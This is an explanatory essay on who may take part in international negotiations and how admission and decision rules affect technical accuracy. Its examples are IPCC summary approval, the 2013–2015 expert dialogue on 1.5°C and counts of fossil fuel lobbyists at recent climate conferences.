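# Who takes part in international AI negotiations, and how the rules affect technical accuracy

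## Who can take part in treaty talks, and what technical accuracy means

Governments have negotiated international rules on chemicals, greenhouse gases, genetic engineering and computer security, and in recent years they have begun to do the same for artificial intelligence (AI). Most of what they have agreed on AI worldwide is non-binding, according to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a paper on global AI governance. A new UN scientific panel on AI met for the first time only in July 2026. In all these fields, diplomats and officials agree the wording, while companies, universities and campaign groups hold much of the knowledge about the technology. Every negotiation therefore has rules on which outsiders may attend and what they may do, and these rules can affect whether the finished text is technically accurate.

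The knowledge gap varies by country. *Multilateral Environmental Agreements Negotiator's Handbook* (Kulovesi, Recio and colleagues, 2024) describes negotiators as often being technical experts who leave procedure to the lawyers. *UNFCCC Architecture and Processes* (2020), a guide to the UN climate talks, says instead that newcomers from developing countries are "most often not climate specialists" and may not fully grasp the talks even after two or three years. Both descriptions are probably right, because a large ministry can send a specialist for each agenda item, while a small one has to send whoever is available.

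### From mandate to amendment

A treaty starts with a mandate, a decision by governments to negotiate on a stated subject, often by a stated date. In 2011, for example, the parties to the UN climate convention, the UNFCCC (parties are governments that have joined a treaty), set up a working group to produce a new agreement by 2015, which led to the Paris Agreement. Early on, governments also settle the modalities, the rules on how the process runs and who may attend and speak. The chair then gathers governments' views and assembles a first negotiating text, usually with help from the secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff.

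Governments respond to that text in plenary, the full meeting of all parties. Drafting is difficult in plenary, so the chair sends the hard questions to smaller groups. Kulovesi and colleagues note that most of the negotiating in any session happens there. A contact group takes on a single issue and usually admits observers. A drafting group settles the wording on a narrow point and normally meets in private. Lawyers may review the result afterwards. In Paris in 2015, a group of legal and linguistic experts checked the draft agreement for clarity and for consistency across six languages. Their mandate barred them from reopening the substance, so correcting a factual mistake was presumably outside their job.

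The text then goes back to plenary for adoption. Governments ratify it, and it enters into force once enough have done so. Changing it later usually requires an amendment, which must also be proposed, adopted and ratified before it enters into force.

Outsiders can take part in treaty talks in several ways. A seat on a national delegation gives them the most access. In *Participation of Non-Governmental Organisations in International Environmental Governance*, Oberthür, Buck and colleagues (2002) report that people from non-governmental organisations (NGOs) in these seats receive inside information, advise the government and sometimes negotiate on its behalf, although some countries invite them only in a non-negotiating role. Far more outsiders come as observers, who are not party to the negotiation and have no vote. More than 14,000 observers attended the 2021 climate conference, alongside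 nearly 22,000 government representatives.

Specialists may also sit on a scientific body, a group of experts that advises the negotiators but doesn't make the decisions. These bodies vary considerably in how independent they are of governments. Under the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting toxic chemicals, governments designate the experts who review which substances to add. Finally, specialists can submit written comments, which require the least access and have the least influence. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reviews existing AI governance initiatives and concludes that outsiders typically come in at the consultation stage and that governments decide whom to include.

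### Five powers that "participation" runs together

An organisation that "takes part" in a negotiation may have one or more of five powers: attending, speaking, seeing drafts, proposing wording and blocking.

Attending means being in the room, and the permission can lapse. Observers may sit in on UNFCCC contact groups unless a third of the parties present object, but the chair can close the group at any point. Speaking usually comes after the governments have finished. Under the default rules for UN conferences, which ECOSOC (1996), the UN's Economic and Social Council, laid down, an accredited NGO may get the chance to address the meeting briefly if the chair and the body agree. (Accreditation is formal admission to a meeting or process.)

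Access to drafts gets less attention than the right to speak but is arguably more useful, because people cannot correct a definition they have not read. An observer may have every official document and still not see the version that a closed drafting group is working on.

Formal proposals of wording generally have to come from a party. Observers can still suggest text to delegates in the corridors, and one working group under the Convention on Biological Diversity lets them present proposals openly if a party supports them. Only parties can block a decision. ECOSOC stated in a resolution that active participation by NGOs, "while welcome, does not entail a negotiating role". In the same resolution, it noted that the UN Charter lets non-member states and UN agencies participate in the Council without a vote but gives NGOs only "consultation".

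A specialist on a national delegation can in practice have a share in all five, at the price of speaking for a government.

### Rules for letting people in and for deciding

Two rules govern most disputes over admission. A non-objection procedure lets an applicant in only if no government objects, while a one-third rule lets an applicant in unless at least a third of the governments present object. Governments usually decide on the text itself by consensus, which means they adopt it without a vote if none of them formally objects, so silence counts as consent. Some treaties allow a vote if consensus fails, often requiring a two-thirds majority.

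A research institute that has embarrassed several governments might apply for admission to a body of 190 states, 40 of which want to keep it out.

| Rule | Decision | Governments needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-objection procedure | Admit the institute | 1 |
| One-third rule, all 190 present | Admit the institute | 64 |
| One-third rule, 120 present | Admit the institute | 40 |
| Consensus | Adopt a text | 1 |
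| Two-thirds vote, all 190 voting | Adopt a text | 64 |

The forty opponents succeed under the non-objection procedure, where one objection is enough. Under the one-third rule, only governments that are present count, so the opponents fail if every government attends but succeed if only 120 attend, including all forty of them.

Parties rarely use these voting thresholds. Kulovesi and colleagues describe voting as exceedingly rare and advise a party to be very certain before it blocks consensus. But negotiators know the rules, and their guesses about how a vote would go can affect what they accept without one. The parties to the UNFCCC have never agreed on a voting rule, so consensus applies there by default. Requiring consensus can help or hurt technical accuracy, because a single government can hold up a bad definition if it is well informed or a good one if it is obstinate.

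Admission rules also differ in how much an applicant's competence counts. The UNFCCC's one-third rule covers any body "qualified in matters covered by the Convention" (quoted in the UNFCCC's *Admission of observers*). Under the 1996 default rules for UN conferences, the secretariat assesses an applicant's expertise and relevance, governments have 14 days to comment, and the applicant may reply. Under the non-objection procedure, a government needs no grounds to object. The International Service for Human Rights' *The Backlash Against Civil Society Access and Participation at the UN* (2018) reports that the government can usually stay anonymous and that the rejected group has no clear way to appeal. In 2016, objections kept 22 groups out of a UN meeting on ending AIDS. The groups worked on addiction or with gay, bisexual and transgender people. Both populations are especially vulnerable to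 the epidemic, so the objections presumably kept out relevant knowledge as well as criticism.

Organisations excluded by an objection can sometimes be reinstated, but they need a government to take up their case. Before the UN's 2024 Summit of the Future, governments had five days to object to a list of applicants, and those that drew objections were removed. UN-Habitat's *Recent cases on stakeholder engagement in United Nations Conferences* (2024) reports that one member state then moved an amendment in the General Assembly, which led to the excluded organisations being reinstated.

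NGOs that already hold "consultative status" with ECOSOC mostly avoid this hurdle, because they are invited to UN events by default. But getting the status is slow. A committee of 19 governments screens the applicants, and in 2026 it had 237 new and 381 deferred applications to consider, according to *NGOs call for fairer ECOSOC accreditation process* (2026), a notice from IDPC, a network of drug policy organisations. A young technical institute will often not have the status, even though it may know more than anyone about a new technology.

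### Four tests of technical accuracy

Technical accuracy means how well a text's facts, definitions, thresholds and inspection rules fit the technology they describe. Four questions make that specific enough to check:

1. Does the text match what specialists knew at the time?
2. Do its definitions cover what the drafters meant to cover, and no more?
3. Can anyone actually carry out its thresholds and inspections?
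4. Can governments correct errors, and how fast?

A treaty clause might require governments to license any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computation. It would match specialist knowledge if, when governments adopted it, specialists thought computation was a fair guide to what a model could do. If specialists disagreed, an accurate text would at least not imply that they agreed. The clause's definitions would fail if a developer could avoid licensing by combining several smaller models, or if they accidentally covered weather forecasting. The threshold would be workable only if an inspector could measure the computation or trust someone else's measurement. If better methods later let developers reach the same ability with a tenth of the computation, the threshold would be out of date, and it would matter how long governments took to change it.

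Judging a text's facts by what specialists knew when it was written avoids hindsight. If the text was accurate then but later became outdated, the problem is a failure to correct it, which is different from having ignored the experts.

Negotiators sometimes leave a definition vague on purpose to reach a compromise. If nobody can tell whether a given device falls under the definition, it has failed. But a vague term can be read to cover a device that nobody had thought of when the talks ended, while a precise one needs an amendment. Vagueness seems to make a definition somewhat more durable but less clear, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how fast the technology changes and whether anyone has the authority to interpret the term later. The parties usually have that authority and use it through decisions at their regular meetings.

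The time it takes to correct a treaty varies enormously. The Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, set up a second round of commitments for 2013 to 2020. The parties adopted it on 8 December 2012. It needed 144 acceptances and did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. It extended the treaty rather than correcting a mistake, but a correction made the same way would take as long.

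Some treaties allow faster changes by letting a revised technical annex take effect after a set time for every party that has not opted out. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer also allows certain "adjustments" without ratification. For a misprint or translation error, the UN circulates a correction and generally allows 90 days for objections. Any state concerned can object that the supposed misprint is substantive and needs an amendment.

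Technical accuracy is separate from whether a treaty is fair, ambitious or legitimate. For example, a treaty can define a weak limit perfectly. A fair treaty shares out burdens and benefits acceptably, an ambitious one demands a lot, and a legitimate one was agreed by the right people in the right way. At Copenhagen in 2009, a small group made up mostly of heads of state and government drafted a climate accord while the official groups were still meeting. Several countries objected that the parties had not approved this process and that the group did not represent them adequately, and the conference only "took note" of the accord. The countries' objections would have been just as strong if every figure in the accord had been correct.

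### How outsiders can make a text more accurate, or less

The most obvious benefit of including outsiders is the information they bring. Companies know their own production processes, and researchers know of results that have not reached a ministry. Tallberg, Agne and colleagues (2015), in *NGO Influence in International Organizations*, argue that NGOs gain influence by exchanging such information for access. But this influence does not guarantee accuracy, because an organisation can supply true facts selectively. Outsiders can also catch errors if they see the draft while it can still be changed.

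Help for small delegations may matter more than either. The UNFCCC commonly caps parallel sessions at two contact groups and four informal consultations, but Kulovesi and colleagues reckon that a smaller delegation can struggle to cover more than one or two groups at once. Such a delegation may be able to judge a technical proposal only if an NGO or university briefs it.

The same channel can lower accuracy. Oberthür and colleagues observe that supplying "objective" information is closely connected to lobbying, and one organisation often does both. The worry about capture is that negotiators who depend on an industry or a campaign for facts will also adopt its preferences, and set a threshold that suits the supplier of the data. Bias can also arise unintentionally, because public-interest groups, especially those from poorer regions, have less money to attend, and the available expertise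 then leans towards the conditions that richer participants know. Such a meeting could accept, without objection, an inspection method that works only in a well-equipped laboratory.

The presence of observers can also change how governments behave, including how freely they share information and whether they are willing to be seen to compromise. An official may admit in private that a national statistic is unreliable but defend it in front of campaigners and rival delegations. Closed meetings reduce that pressure, but they also exclude the people most likely to notice a mistake. One UNFCCC body has recommended that at least the first and last meetings of informal consultations be open to observers, with the parties free to close the rest.

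## Climate science: governments approve the summary line by line

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, but it does no research of its own. Volunteer scientists review the published literature in three working groups, which cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways of limiting it (mitigation). Each group's report runs to more than 1,000 pages, so most users read only its Summary for Policymakers, usually about 30 pages. Governments have to agree on every sentence of that summary, a process called line-by-line approval. The scientists who wrote it are in the room and can object to changes, which few outside specialists can do in a treaty negotiation.

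### How a report is made

Governments first agree on a report's outline, budget and schedule. They and the IPCC's observer organisations then nominate authors. Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC 2018), each working group's bureau, a small elected committee, chooses from the nominees and can add other experts it knows from their publications. It must aim for a range of scientific views and regions. Governments therefore influence the pool of authors, but no single government can veto a name.

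Outside experts review the first draft, and governments and experts review the second. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can find out why a passage changed.

Governments then "accept" the chapters as a whole, without discussing the wording, and "approve" the summary line by line at a session that usually lasts about a week. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes what happens when delegations object to a sentence. If only a few object, they meet the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the hall, and if many do, the chair sets up a contact group. If they still cannot agree, governments can record the disagreement in a footnote or in the minutes, or delete the sentence.

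The authors' power in these sessions rests more on custom than on the rules. The procedures require the summary to be consistent with the chapters, but their only provision on the authors' role is that the coordinating lead authors "should be consulted". According to De Pryck, changing a statement without the authors' consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, calls the authors the designated judges of whether a revision fits the underlying report. They can therefore usually keep out a false sentence, but they have much less power to stop governments from deleting a true one, because a deletion doesn't contradict the chapters. Their last resort is to walk out. The philosopher John Broome, an author of the 2014 synthesis report, recalls that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice but became more cooperative when the authors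 threatened to resign.

Other outsiders have lost access at this stage. At the first approval sessions, in 1990, lobbyists from fossil fuel industries and environmental groups could suggest wording. During the next assessment, a co-chair asked observers to leave the discussion to governments. Outsiders can still take part by joining a national delegation. For the approval of the most recent synthesis report, St Kitts and Nevis sent four delegates, three of them from Climate Analytics, a climate policy institute.

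Hughes estimates that about 30 of the 100 or so governments at a typical session do most of the work. Many of the rest send only one person, and some arrive without having reviewed the draft at home, so they can make only general comments.

### What changes between the draft and the approved text

The most detailed evidence on how approval changes a text comes from *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016). The paper compares the drafts sent to governments with the final versions of the eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments, which the IPCC completed in 2007 and 2014. All eight grew longer, by 17% to 53%.

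For the 2014 summary on impacts, they also listed every change and assigned each one up to two purposes. Of the 886 changes, the summary's authors made 598 before the session, after reading governments' written comments, and 288 came during the session.

| Purpose of the change | Share before the session | Share during the session |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
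| Explanation | 12% | 14% |
| Emphasis and balance | 12% | 17% |
| More complete examples | 8% | 15% |
| Policy relevance | 6% | 15% |

These numbers give some support to the view that approval catches unclear wording, but the written comments deserve most of the credit. Governments can prepare those comments with specialists at home, and authors have weeks to consider them. In the session, delegates mostly asked for more examples and more relevance to policy. De Pryck adds that delegates' comments can give a "reality check" to abstract statements. According to Hughes, government reviewers who have negotiated climate agreements are also quick to notice when authors misdescribe those agreements.

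There are reasons for caution about the study's findings. Field, a co-author of the study, had co-chaired the working group whose summary the team coded, so the team was partly judging its own work. The team recorded the purpose of each change, not whether it made the text more accurate. On a standard readability score, only four of the eight summaries became easier to read. The comparison starts with the draft that governments received, so it misses anything the draft's authors had already left out. De Pryck reports that authors and bureau members check beforehand whether a statement crosses a government's "red line", and that this can lead to self-censorship.

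Contested findings often survive the approval process. In 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, the basis for the idea that the world has a fixed "carbon budget". *Changing climate change*, a study of how that idea entered the IPCC's work, describes the passage as reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved. The IPCC authors had expected resistance because of review comments and rumours, and had prepared the supporting chapter accordingly. Mach and colleagues found that the text on cumulative emissions grew from 145 words to 275.

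Two of the eight summaries, both approved in unusually tense sessions, lost a lot of text as well as gaining some. The 2007 summary on impacts lost 47 words for every 100 added, and the 2014 summary on mitigation lost 33. The other six each lost 17 or fewer.

### Berlin, April 2014

When governments met in Berlin to approve the mitigation summary, they were also negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. The draft contained graphs that grouped countries' emissions by region or income. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* (Pidcock, 2014) reports that the material showed industrialised countries had contributed most to past emissions, but that their emissions had begun to level off while those of upper-middle-income countries were growing rapidly.

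The grouping mattered because the Kyoto Protocol had set emission targets only for developed countries. Several large developing countries wanted to keep that division in the next agreement, and splitting developing countries by income would have made the division harder to defend. A contact group discussed the problem over three days and failed to agree, so governments removed the graphs and the related paragraphs. Mach and colleagues count three removed figures with ten panels, while Hughes counts four. All the material stayed in the full report.

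Two of the objections served the interests of the side that made them but also had some technical merit. In its written comments, China had complained that the draft ignored population and emphasised the years 2000 to 2010, a period "highly sensitive to its starting and ending years". A comment from the developed-country side objected to a sentence that put much of the causal responsibility on developed countries, because developing countries had produced 48% of emissions since 1850. Showing both the recent and the historical trend, in total and per person, would have largely answered both objections. It would also have made the summary longer, but governments and authors usually settle such disputes by adding text. Some delegations, however, objected to the categories themselves. Bolivia's delegate said that income groups might suit scientific results but not policymaking, according to Third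 World Network, a group of NGO observers.

A section on international cooperation fared even worse. Robert Stavins, the Harvard economist who shared responsibility for drafting it, published his letter of complaint to the co-chairs. *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins, 2014) describes a contact group that started at about 11 p.m. on the last Friday and had two hours to find acceptable wording. The group removed almost 75% of the text, sometimes because one or two countries insisted. Mach and colleagues, counting from an earlier draft, put the cut at two-thirds, from 677 words to 233. Several delegates were climate negotiators, and the section assessed agreements that they or their colleagues had negotiated. Stavins called this an "irreconcilable conflict of interest" and blamed the procedure rather than any particular country, because nearly all the delegates behaved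 the same way.

Others who wrote the report disagreed about Berlin in three articles in *Science*. David Victor and colleagues complained that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had agreed were robust. Victor told National Geographic (2014) that bodies requiring consensus handle politically difficult topics very badly and that he saw no way to fix this. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group, replied in effect that the authors' involvement had kept the summary consistent with the full report, and so scientifically credible. Navroz Dubash and colleagues defended government approval, arguing that it distinguishes the IPCC from any number of technical reports and that shielding the scientists from governments would make the summary less relevant to policy. They wanted scientists and governments to talk more, and earlier.

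Victor and Edenhofer can both be right, because Victor was complaining about the cuts and Edenhofer was defending the sentences that remained. Dubash and colleagues make a good point that a dispute over categories that everyone could see coming should not have been left to the final week. But earlier discussion would probably not have saved Stavins's section, since the delegates objected to having their own agreements assessed at all.

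### False statements and missing ones

Stavins's letter is among the harshest criticisms from inside the IPCC, but it doesn't identify any false sentence that governments put into the summary. Governments have tried to weaken sentences. In 2007, China and Saudi Arabia proposed softening the finding that human greenhouse gas emissions had "very likely" caused most of the observed warming, but the final text kept the phrase. In 2022, Saudi Arabia intervened seven times to add the word "unabated" to passages on cutting emissions, which would exempt fossil fuels burned with carbon capture. Hughes notes that repeated insertions of this kind can blur a sentence's meaning. That makes the sentence less accurate, though it may still be true.

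The IPCC's best-known factual mistake was in a chapter that had been through expert and government review but not line-by-line approval. The chapter, part of the 2007 assessment, wrongly stated that the Himalayas would lose all their glaciers within about 25 years. It is hard to blame governments' approval for this mistake, though one case doesn't prove much, and nobody could go through thousands of pages sentence by sentence. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* lists the mistake among the events that led the IPCC to change its procedures, which now include a protocol for investigating and correcting errors.

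The evidence for omissions is much stronger, and both sides of the argument over how to group countries have caused them. In 2022, the United States objected to the labels "developed" and "developing" in a figure on investment in mitigation, and governments dropped the figure after the United States and China deadlocked, according to Third World Network. Despite losing the figure, the summary grew from 31 pages to 53 during approval. Hughes suspects that some governments may have wanted the extra length because it made the findings harder to communicate.

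An omission does less damage if readers can find the missing material elsewhere, and Stavins stressed that governments had left the chapters and the longer Technical Summary unchanged. But few people outside the field read those. A minister who relied on the 2014 summary would have read nothing false about emissions but would not have learned which groups of countries were driving the recent increase. Governments could have recorded their disagreement in a footnote instead of deleting the graphs. De Pryck observes that delegates are reluctant to let the summary name their countries, which may be why they rarely use such footnotes.

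Approval seems to make a finding more awkward for governments to deny, which helps negotiators who want to rely on it, but it is much weaker than a commitment. Supporters of approval also argue that it binds governments to the findings, and delegates generally expect that nobody will reopen an approved statement in the climate talks. But in 2018 the United States approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming and had the minutes record that this was not an endorsement of all its findings. At the next climate conference, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a text that would have "welcomed" the report.

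### The dispute over the seventh assessment

Governments also have to agree on when the reports come out, and for the seventh assessment they have failed to do so at six consecutive sessions since 2024. They disagree about the global stocktake, a review of collective progress that the Paris Agreement requires every five years. The second one ends in late 2028. A large group of countries wants all three working group reports finished by then. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the loudest in asking for the reports on impacts and mitigation to come afterwards, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa. That session got as far as four options, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists:

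| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Those who favour a later date argue that a 2028 deadline leaves the authors unusually little time, since the IPCC chose them only in August 2025, and that politics shouldn't set the schedule for science. The worry about haste is reasonable, because the IPCC's own procedures call for enough time for a full review, and mistakes can get through a rushed one. But some of the countries involved also have other motives, if Climate Analytics (2025) is right that many governments with fossil fuel interests tried to keep the IPCC's conclusions out of the first stocktake. Climate Analytics itself takes part in these disputes and favours the earlier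 dates.

The dispute then spread to the budget. Some countries objected to proposals because they seemed to favour a particular timetable, and the Addis Ababa session ended without a budget. Countries at the November climate conference in Turkey also failed to agree on a text that covered the timetable, according to New Vision's *Scientists urge end to impasse over UN climate reports* (2026). At an online session in early December, governments agreed on a partial budget for 2027 and postponed the decision on the timetable again. More than 30 African countries had warned that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it hard for them to take part. In Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December session, a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part.

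Jim Skea, who chairs the IPCC, said in April that the reports could be ready by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the schedule before the end of 2026. Unless that deadline is flexible, the stocktake will lack at least part of the assessment. For impacts and mitigation, it would then rely on reports from 2022, which will be more than six years old and omit newer research. Even under the fastest option, only the physical science report would come out before the stocktake's technical phase closes in June 2028, so negotiators would have little time to absorb the other two.

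The slowest option would give the authors covering impacts and mitigation nine or ten more months than the fastest, which might well produce better reports. But the next stocktake isn't due until 2033, when those reports would be about four years old.

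## Climate negotiations: observers, lobbyists and the expert dialogue on 1.5°C

The IPCC's findings can affect a climate treaty only if governments take them up in the UN climate talks, which lead up to an annual conference, the COP. Far more outsiders attend a COP than an IPCC approval session, but governments have no duty to consult them about wording. The 2015 conference in Paris drew more than 36,000 people, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2015). Nearly 23,100 of them represented governments, 9,400 represented UN agencies, other international bodies and civil society groups, and 3,700 were from the media.

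### Who gets in, and how far

The UNFCCC admits observers under the one-third rule, but only non-profit organisations can apply. An oil company therefore cannot register in its own name and often sends people through a trade association. The secretariat sorts most observers into nine constituencies: business, environmental groups, research institutes, trade unions, farmers, indigenous peoples, local governments, women's groups and young people. When speaking time is short, it goes to constituencies rather than single organisations. An institute that wants to correct one definition may therefore have to fit its point into a brief statement made on behalf of many organisations.

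In the second week of the Paris talks, much of the work moved from contact groups, which observers can usually follow, to bilateral meetings and informal consultations among ministers.

People with a government badge avoid many of these limits, and other governments have no say in who gets one. A government can put outsiders on its official delegation or give "Party overflow" badges to guests who are not on it.

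### Questioning the scientists face to face

In 2010, governments adopted the goal of keeping warming below 2°C and agreed to review it between 2013 and 2015, when they would consider tightening it to 1.5°C. To support the review, they set up the Structured Expert Dialogue, in which delegates could question scientists directly. UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015) records that 53 experts gave 60 presentations and that 20 more joined the discussions. Thirty of the experts came from the IPCC, and others from UN agencies, treaty bodies and regional organisations, including the Pacific islands' environment programme. Delegates asked about 260 questions and received more than 330 answers. Observers could attend every session.

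Andreas Fischlin, a vice-chair of an IPCC working group, ran the dialogue with Zou Ji of China. In *A new science-policy interface*, Fischlin (2016) attributes much of the dialogue's value to its format. The organisers sent out guiding questions in advance and planned to spend only a third of the 34.5 hours on presentations. Speakers overran, but discussion still took more time than presentations, which left room for follow-up questions. Some delegates would cite a page of an IPCC report and ask its author to confirm what it said, so that the answer went on the record. Someone who had helped write a finding could also immediately correct a delegate who had misread it.

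Fischlin reports that nearly everyone thought the dialogue had served its purpose, though he was judging his own work. Some developing countries complained afterwards that its findings were a selective version of the IPCC's.

The two facilitators wrote the dialogue's final report without line-by-line approval from governments, which gave them more freedom than the IPCC's authors had. In March 2014, delegates approving the IPCC's summary on impacts could not agree whether a chart should have a line at 1.5°C, and ended up with no temperature lines. The dialogue's report compared 1.5°C and 2°C directly. At 1.5°C, up to half of the world's coral reefs might survive, and sea level rise might stay below one metre. The experts expected significantly lower risks for polar regions, high mountains, the tropics and low-lying coasts, but found the difference harder to assess for farming and human societies.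 Staying within 1.5°C would take the same technologies as 2°C, but sooner and at higher cost. It would also depend more on removing carbon dioxide from the air after a temporary overshoot.

The facilitators called the science on 1.5°C "less robust" and thought that governments might have to keep considering a 1.5°C goal. But they advised governments to stop treating 2°C as a "guardrail" up to which everyone would be safe, and instead to see it as a "defence line" and aim as far below it as possible.

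### Where the 1.5°C wording came from

Seven months later, the Paris Agreement set the goal of holding warming to "well below 2°C" and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The facilitators had used the same phrase, "well below 2°C", in the last of their ten main messages. Fischlin describes their report as a basis for the Paris negotiations. The UNFCCC secretariat's *Summary of the SED* presents the goal as the outcome of the review, which the Agreement then reflected.

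At talks in Bonn in June 2015, Saudi Arabia and China wanted governments to adopt only procedural conclusions about the expert dialogue on 1.5°C, while small island states, the EU and others wanted its findings in a draft decision (Chiew 2015). A lawyer from the secretariat advised that the mandate allowed either, but Saudi Arabia kept disputing the meaning of the word "report". *2013-2015 Review*, Chiew's article for Third World Network, describes the informal consultations country by country. It gives little beyond the resulting text for a six-hour "Friends of the Chair" meeting, a smaller format that chairs use to break deadlocks.

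The same group tried again in Paris and failed, so the dialogue's official route into the negotiations produced no agreed recommendation. Climate Action Network's *Unstructured Indecision* (2015), a campaigners' newsletter, reports that Saudi Arabia objected to the draft decision, which still contained three options for the goal. The conference president later proposed a decision, UNFCCC's *The 2013−2015 review* (2015), that took note of the ten messages and set the goal in the same words as the Agreement. But it is dated 12 December, the day governments adopted the Agreement, so it probably copied wording that ministers had already settled elsewhere.

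The main rival explanation for the 1.5°C target is pressure from vulnerable countries. *A history of the 1.5°C target* (Cointe and Guillemot, 2023) traces the number to a political push within the talks, which the IPCC endorsed only later. According to *The Paris Agreement and climate change negotiations* (Ourbak and Magnan, 2017), the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) had demanded a 1.5°C limit since 2008, and more than 100 countries supported one by the start of the Paris conference. The High Ambition Coalition, an alliance that the Marshall Islands formed before the conference, also claims some credit.

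These explanations overlap, because AOSIS had proposed the dialogue, as its spokesperson reminded the Bonn meeting. AOSIS members then used the results. Before Paris, Pacific island leaders declared that the 2°C "guardrail" was no longer safe for their countries' survival. Most likely, political pressure got 1.5°C into the text, while the dialogue made it harder for opponents to dismiss the number as unscientific. The dialogue probably had more influence on "well below 2 °C", where its advice was firmer and the wording matches. Without the coalition, though, the conference could easily have noted the dialogue's report and done nothing more with it.

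The Paris wording is firm about 2°C and more tentative about 1.5°C, which fits what the experts had told governments. Governments also asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C and agreed to hold the dialogue again at the next review, which gave them a way to revisit the goal. But the Agreement does not specify which years count as "pre-industrial" or how many years of temperatures to average, although experts in the dialogue had warned against judging trends from only a few years. Governments could therefore disagree about whether the world had crossed the limit.

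### Lawyers and scientists on small delegations

Small island states also relied on outside lawyers and scientists to advise and represent them. In the early 1990s, lawyers from the London-based Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development (FIELD) advised AOSIS while governments were negotiating the UNFCCC, and some sat on island delegations. Scientists from Climate Analytics have represented St Kitts and Nevis at the IPCC. In Paris, Ian Fry, an Australian specialist in environmental law, negotiated for Tuvalu and represented the group of least developed countries.

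Such advisers probably make a text more accurate by helping small delegations check technical claims, though a country can end up adopting its adviser's priorities. Ourbak and Magnan credit skilled negotiators and advisers with helping AOSIS act as a bloc, which is evidence that they strengthened its bargaining power but not that they improved the drafting.

### Counting fossil fuel lobbyists

Companies with a stake in the outcome use government badges too. The best-known counts come from Kick Big Polluters Out, a coalition of campaign groups that searches the UN's provisional list of participants. Up to 2025, it counted a delegate as a fossil fuel lobbyist if it could reasonably assume that the person's organisation aimed to influence policy in the industry's interest. This definition covers trade associations as well as oil companies, and the counts depend on what people disclose when they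 register.

On this definition, at least 1,773 lobbyists had access to COP29 in Baku in 2024, according to Global Witness' *Fossil fuel lobbyists eclipse delegations from most climate-vulnerable nations at COP29*. Kick Big Polluters Out's *Fossil fuel lobbyists flood COP30 climate talks in Brazil* (2025) gives a figure of more than 1,600 for COP30 in Belém the following year, or about one in 25 attendees, the largest share so far. The share rose by 12% even though the number seems to have fallen, which implies that Belém was a smaller conference.

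For COP31, held in Antalya in November 2026, the coalition counted something else. Kick Big Polluters Out's *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026) lists 103 organisations that obstruct climate policy or are badly out of line with it, judging by scores from InfluenceMap, a think tank that rates corporate lobbying. Sixty belong to the fossil fuel industry, while others are banks, food companies and technology companies. Their delegates came by four routes:

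| Badge | Delegates |
|---|---|
| Party overflow (governments' guests) | 222 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 203 |
| Guest of the host country, Turkey | 45 |
| Official negotiating delegation | 31 |

These add up to 501. The drop from 1,600 does not show that fewer fossil fuel lobbyists attended, because the new list includes Amazon and leaves out any oil company whose score was not bad enough.

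The figures also depend on who is counting. *Polluting Industries Swarm COP31, Outnumber Climate-Vulnerable Nations* (Anderson, 2026) cites a separate count in which Italy alone brought 50 fossil fuel representatives to Antalya, up from 12 in Belém. The coalition found only 31 people on all official delegations combined, so the two counts must differ on who is a lobbyist or who belongs to a delegation. *EU brings fewer fossil fuel lobbyists to COP31 following public pressure* (Sabido, 2026) reports a fall in the number brought by EU governments overall.

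A participant list shows who had a badge, but not whether that person met a negotiator or suggested a sentence. Some company staff may have come mainly to meet investors or customers. To show influence on the text, a researcher would have to match a company's proposal to a change in the wording, then rule out the possibility that a government wanted the change anyway. The second step is especially difficult because governments can share companies' interests. Saudi Arabia, a major oil exporter, resisted the dialogue's findings through its own delegation.

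### Disclosure and exclusion

Since 2023, the secretariat has required participants to state their affiliation when they register. For COP30 it also asked observers to disclose who was paying for their attendance and to confirm that their aims were in line with the Convention's, but it did not require this of people on government delegations. Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, says the talks still have no formal conflict-of-interest policy on fossil fuel participation. It called on the COP31 presidency to publish its full team lists, its funding and summaries of its meetings with outside groups. The summaries would probably be the most useful to researchers tracing influence.

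Turkey and Australia shared the leadership of COP31, with Australia in charge of the negotiations and the draft texts. An industry adviser on the Australian team would have been closer to the drafting than hundreds of lobbyists in the corridors. In its *Open letter to Minister Bowen* (2026), Transparency International Australia announced that a coalition had called on the Australian climate minister to keep fossil fuel influence out of the conference.

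Supporters of exclusion argue that companies that profit from delay shouldn't help write the rules. They have a precedent in the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, which requires governments to protect health policy from the tobacco industry's commercial interests. On the other side, energy companies know a great deal about technologies and costs and will have to make many of the emission cuts. The Peruvian and French presidencies brought companies and other non-state actors "inside the COP walls" before Paris because they wanted commitments from them.

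Both arguments apply to the International Emissions Trading Association, a business group for carbon markets, whose 29 people made up the largest delegation in the coalition's COP31 count. The association presumably understands carbon accounting rules better than most delegates do, and its members can gain or lose money from those rules.

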